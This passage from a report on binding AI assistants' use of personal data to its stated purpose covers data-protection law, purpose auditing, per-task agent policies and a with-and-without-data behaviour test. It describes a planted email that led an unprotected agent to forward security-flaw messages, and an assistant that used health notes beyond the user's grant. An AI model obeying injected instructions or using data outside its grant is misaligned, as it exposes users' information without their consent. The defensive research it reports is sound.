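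Her actual case allows better evidence, because her notes were used to train only a separate adapter. If an outside party had recorded a cryptographic fingerprint of the base model before her employer received the notes, a matching fingerprint in April would show that the base model had learned nothing from them, but it wouldn't rule out that someone had kept a copy of the adapter.

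## What it would take to bind behaviour to a purpose

Removing what Ana's assistant learned would enforce the end date of her grant but not its purpose. The purpose already applied in March, when the assistant was allowed to read her notes but to use them only to schedule her leave. To enforce that limit, somebody has to state the purpose precisely enough for a person or a program to tell whether an action serves it.

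### Purposes in data protection law

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process them further in ways incompatible with those purposes. To use the data for a new purpose, an organisation can ask for consent or assess whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one.

Article 6(4) lists five factors for that assessment. They might apply as follows to two uses of Ana's notes that go beyond booking leave:

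| Factor | Keeping the day after treatment free of meetings | Steering her away from demanding projects |
|---|---|---|
| Link with the original purpose | Close | Weak |
| Context, including her relationship with the organisation | Employee and employer | Employee and employer |
| Nature of the data | Health | Health |
| Possible consequences for her | Easier recovery, but colleagues may notice a pattern | Slower promotion |
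| Safeguards | The calendar can show "busy" without a reason | None that would remove the effect |

Keeping the day free looks much more compatible, but the article gives the factors no weights, so an assessor who cares most about the sensitivity of health data could reject both uses. Even a favourable assessment wouldn't be enough on its own, because Article 9 separately restricts the use of health data.

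Biega (2023), in *Data Repurposing through Compatibility*, examined whether software could make compatibility assessments and concluded that it could only supply evidence for a human decision. In one example, a streaming service adds a new genre of film and wants to recommend it using people's ratings of other genres. On a broad view, anything that helps the recommender work is compatible, but on a narrow view even a new genre may be a new purpose. Regulators had done little to settle such questions. In a public database of GDPR penalties, Biega found only one case that cited Article 6(4), and the organisation in that case had made no assessment.

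India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 uses a closed list instead. Without consent, an organisation may process personal data only for the "legitimate uses" in Section 7, such as responding to a medical emergency or obeying a court order. A list is easier to check than five unweighted factors, but its entries can be broad. One entry covers "the purposes of employment", and an employer could argue that these include choosing Ana's projects.

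Broadly worded purposes weaken the European rule too, as the chatbot operator's "personalised assistance" did in the cancer survivor's case. Some critics argue that the law should abandon purpose limitation because data is most valuable when companies can reuse it freely. In *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, Biega and Finck (2021) reply that many data-driven systems could work with much less data. They attribute the difficulties in applying the law to weak enforcement, a lack of concrete guidance, conflicts between the GDPR's own principles, and the cost of removing personal data from trained models.

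### Purpose limits for trained models

The GDPR doesn't stop an organisation from passing on an anonymous model for a new purpose. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, imagine hospital researchers who train a model to recognise depression from volunteers' voices. An insurer then buys the anonymous model and uses it to screen people who phone about a policy. The GDPR covers the insurer's use of the callers' data, but the callers may have to consent to it to get insurance.

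Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that an organisation should be able to train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which the training data was collected. Anyone training a model on an anonymous dataset would have to prove what those purposes were. The hospital could then share its model for diagnosis but not for pricing insurance. Unlike the FTC's deletion orders, the rule wouldn't depend on a company having broken the law. It would also protect the callers, whose data was never used in training.

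The proposal suits a model with one job better than a general assistant. An assistant that learned from thousands of sources, each with its own purpose, could be used only for purposes that all the sources share, and there may be none. Much existing data would also fail the test. Funta and Kohlenz note in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect sales data for the explicit purpose of training models.

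A technical method has a similar weakness. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes how to alter data so that one chosen model performs almost as well as before but other models fail. On a standard set of photographs, the chosen model classified 80.2% of the altered images correctly, compared with 80.3% of the originals, while the other models' accuracy fell to about 0.1%. The method is meant to help enforce purpose limitation, but it binds data to a model rather than a purpose. If the chosen model is a general assistant, its operator can still use the data for anything.

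### Stated purposes and actual plans

Computer scientists first tried to enforce purposes by attaching them to records. In purpose-based access control, developed by Byun, Li and others, each sensitive record and each user's role has a list of purposes, and the system grants access if the purposes match. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012), in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, object that the method doesn't explain which purposes belong to which roles. It also doesn't check whether people use a record for the purpose that got them access. A doctor can open a record as a doctor and then gossip about it. The problem is worse for an AI assistant, whose single role covers almost every purpose its user has. AgentCap's tokens include an intent for each action, but the model itself declares that intent.

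Tschantz and colleagues propose that an action is for a purpose if the agent chose it as part of a plan to achieve that purpose, whether or not the action succeeds. They tested this definition on 187 people, using a hospital rule that staff may share a patient's record with a specialist only for treatment. When a case worker planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the case worker planned only to cut costs but the treatment succeeded, 71% said the case worker had broken it. The descriptions stated the plan outright, which may have encouraged people to judge by it.

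### Auditing a plan

An auditor can't observe a plan, but can work out what someone pursuing only the permitted purpose would have done and compare that with the log. In the main example from Tschantz and colleagues, a doctor takes an X-ray at a hospital and can send the patient's record to a private clinic that the doctor owns. The rule allows the doctor to send the record only for treatment.

The X-ray has a 90% chance of being clear enough for an immediate diagnosis. If it is unclear, the clinic's test has an 80% chance of providing one. A diagnosis is worth 12 points for treatment, and each referral is worth 9 points for profit. Suppose also that a result loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. After the X-ray, the doctor's options have these values:

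| X-ray | Doctor's next action | Value for treatment | Value for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Diagnose now | 12 | 0 |
| Clear | Send the record, then diagnose | 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 | 9 |
| Unclear | Send the record | 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 | 9 |
| Unclear | Stop | 0 | 0 |

If the log shows that the doctor sent a clear X-ray, the auditor has found a violation, because a doctor planning only for treatment would have diagnosed the patient at once. If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best choice for both treatment and profit, so the auditor can't tell from that referral which purpose the doctor had.

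Tschantz and colleagues go further and say that the doctor's entire strategy could be the best one for either purpose. Their numbers don't support this, because a doctor interested only in profit would also send clear X-rays, earning 9 points instead of none. The logs of many patients could therefore expose such a doctor, but not one who enjoys the profit and refers only patients who need the test. Tschantz and colleagues consider compliance practically impossible to prove, but argue that this matters little if the person does what the permitted purpose requires.

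An auditor can also use the method to judge whether someone may read a record in case it proves useful. In one simulation, a doctor could either read the file of a patient who had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming in next, or study general medical literature. Reading the file served the purpose of treatment only if it would improve that patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. An assistant that keeps a diagnosis because it might help with some future task would struggle to meet such a standard.

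The method is hard to apply to assistants because somebody has to assign a value to every action for every purpose. The calculations also grow quickly. With 16,250 possible situations, one audit took between four and 70 minutes on a laptop of the time. A faster computer would shorten the audit, but somebody would still have to choose the values. Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) also noted in *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* that purposes can mix within a plan. For example, Ana's assistant might book a Wednesday off because she needs to recover and because no project is due that day.

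### Acting as if the information were unknown

An agent may have used forbidden information to choose an action even if the action serves a permitted purpose. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) gives the example of an advertising network that promises not to use a visitor's gender for marketing. The network may open the visitor's record for other reasons, so opening it doesn't prove that the network broke its promise. The auditor instead works out what the network would do if it couldn't tell women's records from men's.

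Suppose that the network has three advertisements:

| Advertisement | Value if the visitor is a woman | Value if the visitor is a man | Average, if half the visitors are women |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |

A network that ignored gender would show B to everyone. If it shows A to women and C to men, the auditor has good grounds to investigate.

However, the network could make two equally effective versions of B and show one to women and the other to men. Each choice would be consistent with ignoring gender, so an audit of one visitor at a time would find nothing. The network would still be using gender, perhaps to signal it to somebody else. Tschantz and colleagues point out that the auditor could detect this by comparing how the network treats women and men. The auditor would then be looking for any difference in behaviour, including ones that don't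 help the network sell anything.

### Writing a policy for each task

Developers of AI agents have mostly tried to prevent misuse in advance instead of auditing for it afterwards. A fixed policy works poorly for an agent that does many jobs. In an example from *Sapien* (2026), sending money may be right when the user has asked the agent to issue refunds, but is theft when the user has asked it to summarise an inbox. The agent's only fixed purpose, to do what the user asks, is too broad to distinguish the two cases.

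In *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025), developers or tools based on language models prepare policies for different user intentions in advance. In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) have a language model write a new policy for each request. The model receives the request and information that the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts, but not the text of emails, which could contain hidden instructions. Ordinary software then checks every action against the policy.

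The example policy for a request to answer urgent work emails lets the agent send messages from Alice's account to addresses at her company if the subject line contains "urgent", and it blocks deletion. These conditions are precise enough for software to check, but they only approximate the purpose. The policy sets no condition on the body of the message, so an agent could include someone's diagnosis.

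Tsai and Bagdasarian tested their system, Conseca, on 20 tasks involving files and email, and averaged the results over five trials:

| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate forwarding? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion allowed | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes allowed | 0 | Yes |
| Written for each task | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column comes from one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security flaws. Conseca allowed this only when the user had asked the agent to carry out tasks in urgent emails. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when its task was to sort them. The result is encouraging, but one attack can't show how often the model writes a policy that is too loose. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that a policy is only as good as the model's understanding of what the user wants.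 Because the model can't read untrusted emails, it can't predict what a request such as "do what my manager's email asks" will require.

*Sapien* makes the policies stateful, so they can take the agent's earlier actions into account. This matters because sending a message may be harmless before the agent reads a medical file and harmful afterwards. But neither design measures how often an agent uses a fact for the wrong purpose while taking an allowed action. The 2026 tests by Gupta and colleagues come closer to measuring this, and even the best model they tested used or passed on some facts when it should not have.

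### Six requirements

For an operator to enforce a purpose on an assistant that learns, the system would need all of the following:

1. **A recorded purpose.** The grant should list the actions it permits and the settings it rules out. "Create, move or cancel leave" is something software can check, while "help Ana at work" is not.
2. **Provenance on derived state.** Every summary, skill and adapter needs a record of its sources, or the operator can't tell which purposes apply to it.
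3. **A check at each use.** Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish rights to access data, draw inferences, use tools and take actions. Ordinary access control covers only access to data, so a system that stops there can't enforce a purpose.
4. **Expiry that reaches derived state.** When a grant ends, everything made from the source must become unusable, and the operator must delete it if the law or the grant requires that.
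5. **Separation of what can't carry a label.** Weights mix their sources, so information with a limited purpose should stay out of shared weights or go into a part that the operator can remove.
6. **A test of behaviour.** Outside the purpose, the system should act as it would if it had never received the data.

The first five are controls, and any of them can fail unnoticed. The test is needed because a missing provenance link or a purpose the software misread may show up only in what the assistant does.

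### Comparing an assistant with and without the data

KC and colleagues describe a person who tells a chatbot about having terminal cancer. An insurer's system with access to the chatbot's memory later recommends refusing that person life insurance. The refusal need not mention cancer, so reading it wouldn't show what had influenced it. Detecting the influence would require a comparison with the system's recommendation for the same person if they had never mentioned the illness. In that case, it might have recommended cover.

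An auditor of a person or an outside company has to calculate what would have happened without the information. The operator of an AI assistant can run a second copy and find out. Let *A* be the assistant that received the data, and let *A*₀ be an otherwise identical assistant that never did. For a task *x*, let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that *A* takes action *y*, and *P*₀(*y* | *x*) the probability that *A*₀ does. The gap between them is

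Δ(*x*) = ½ Σ_y |*P*(*y* | *x*) − *P*₀(*y* | *x*)|.

A gap of 0 means the two behave alike, and a gap of 1 means they never take the same action. The assistant passes if Δ(*x*) is at most a small tolerance ε for every task outside the grant. With ε = 0, this test is a form of noninterference. After the grant ends, every task is outside it, including scheduling leave.

Suppose that each assistant suggests a project for Ana 100 times. *A*₀ suggests a demanding one 30 times and *A* only 12 times, so the estimated gap is 0.18. That is about three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But to detect a gap of 0.01 with a standard error half that size, the operator would need about 17,000 runs of each assistant for that one task. A pass is therefore good evidence against a large influence on the tested tasks, but not against a small influence or an influence on other tasks.

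The operator also has to decide what information *A*₀ should have. Ana's booked leave is a permitted result of the grant, so it belongs in both calendars. Both assistants should also have any health information about her that came from elsewhere, such as her request for directions to a clinic. But *A*₀'s calendar shouldn't include the days that *A* kept free of meetings because of her notes. If it did, both assistants might copy the pattern, and the test wouldn't detect it.

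*A*₀ is easy to create if the data affected only memory and a separate adapter. The operator can start from a copy saved before the grant and replay everything except the notes and anything derived from them. If the data helped train shared weights, creating *A*₀ means retraining the model without it. AfterDeleteBench already compares agents this way to see what information remains after a deletion, and the same approach could measure their behaviour.

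### Ana's assistant on 1 April

When Ana's grant ended, her assistant still had the summary, the habit and the adapter. Her employer could meet most of the requirements for them with existing methods, provided it had built the system for this before the assistant read the notes:

| Requirement | Summary | Habit of keeping days free | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded purpose | Yes | Only if the habit is a written rule | Yes, for the whole adapter |
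| Provenance | Yes, if the software logged every source | Only if the habit is a written rule | Yes, from the training records |
| Check at each use | Partly, since a model must judge unclear cases | Partly, and only for a written rule | Partly, since software must recognise leave planning |
| Expiry | Yes, by deletion | Partly, since the calendar may preserve the pattern | Yes, by blocking and deletion |
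| Separation | Not needed, since it can carry a label | Yes, if the rule stays out of the weights | Yes |
| Test with and without the data | On a sample of tasks | On a sample of tasks | On a sample of tasks |

The notes themselves are the easiest to deal with. The employer ends the assistant's access to them, and a proxy or an expiring token can do this automatically.

The assistant should have labelled the summary "scheduling leave, until 31 March" when it wrote it. In March, the software could then have supplied the summary for a leave request and withheld it from a performance review. A request to arrange cover for Ana would have been less clear, and a model judging it might have made a mistake. From 1 April, the software would not need to judge the purpose because the permission would have expired. It would use the provenance record to find and delete the summary and anything made from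 it. A revocation counter would also stop the assistant from relying on a copy in a restored backup, but the employer would still have to erase the text.

The habit was probably outside the grant from the start. Ana shared her notes so that the assistant could schedule leave, and the assistant used them to arrange meetings. She may well have liked the result, and the use looks fairly compatible with her purpose, but she hadn't agreed to it. A strict check would have blocked the habit in March or required the assistant to ask her first.

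If the assistant saved the habit as a written rule, the employer can delete it like the summary. But the assistant may have no rule and may just be continuing a pattern it sees in the calendar. Deleting Ana's notes and the summary then wouldn't change what it does. The employer would have to cancel the upcoming free days and keep the assistant from learning from the past ones. That is practical only if the software marked those days as derived from her notes when it created them. If Ana wants to keep the days free, she can ask for that directly, and the new grant would cover the dates without revealing the reason.

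The adapter already meets the separation requirement. It switches on only when the assistant plans leave, so in March its use was limited to that purpose as far as the software recognised leave planning correctly. On 1 April the employer blocks the adapter and then deletes every copy. The assistant should then behave like the base model, though not necessarily word for word, so a test should compare how often each action occurs.

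The leave already booked can stay, since Ana asked for it. The assistant must not repeat anything it told her manager in March.

The employer could then run the comparison on the tasks Ana's health is most likely to affect, such as project suggestions, meeting times and travel. If the assistant passes, she has reasonable evidence that her notes no longer have a large effect on those tasks. If it fails, the employer knows that something made from her notes is still in use, and can find it by repeating the test with one stored item removed at a time.

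All of this would be harder if the employer had trained a shared model on her notes and those of thousands of colleagues. The weights would contain no separate record of her purpose, and on 1 April the employer could meet the requirements for expiry and separation only by retraining the model or returning to an earlier copy.
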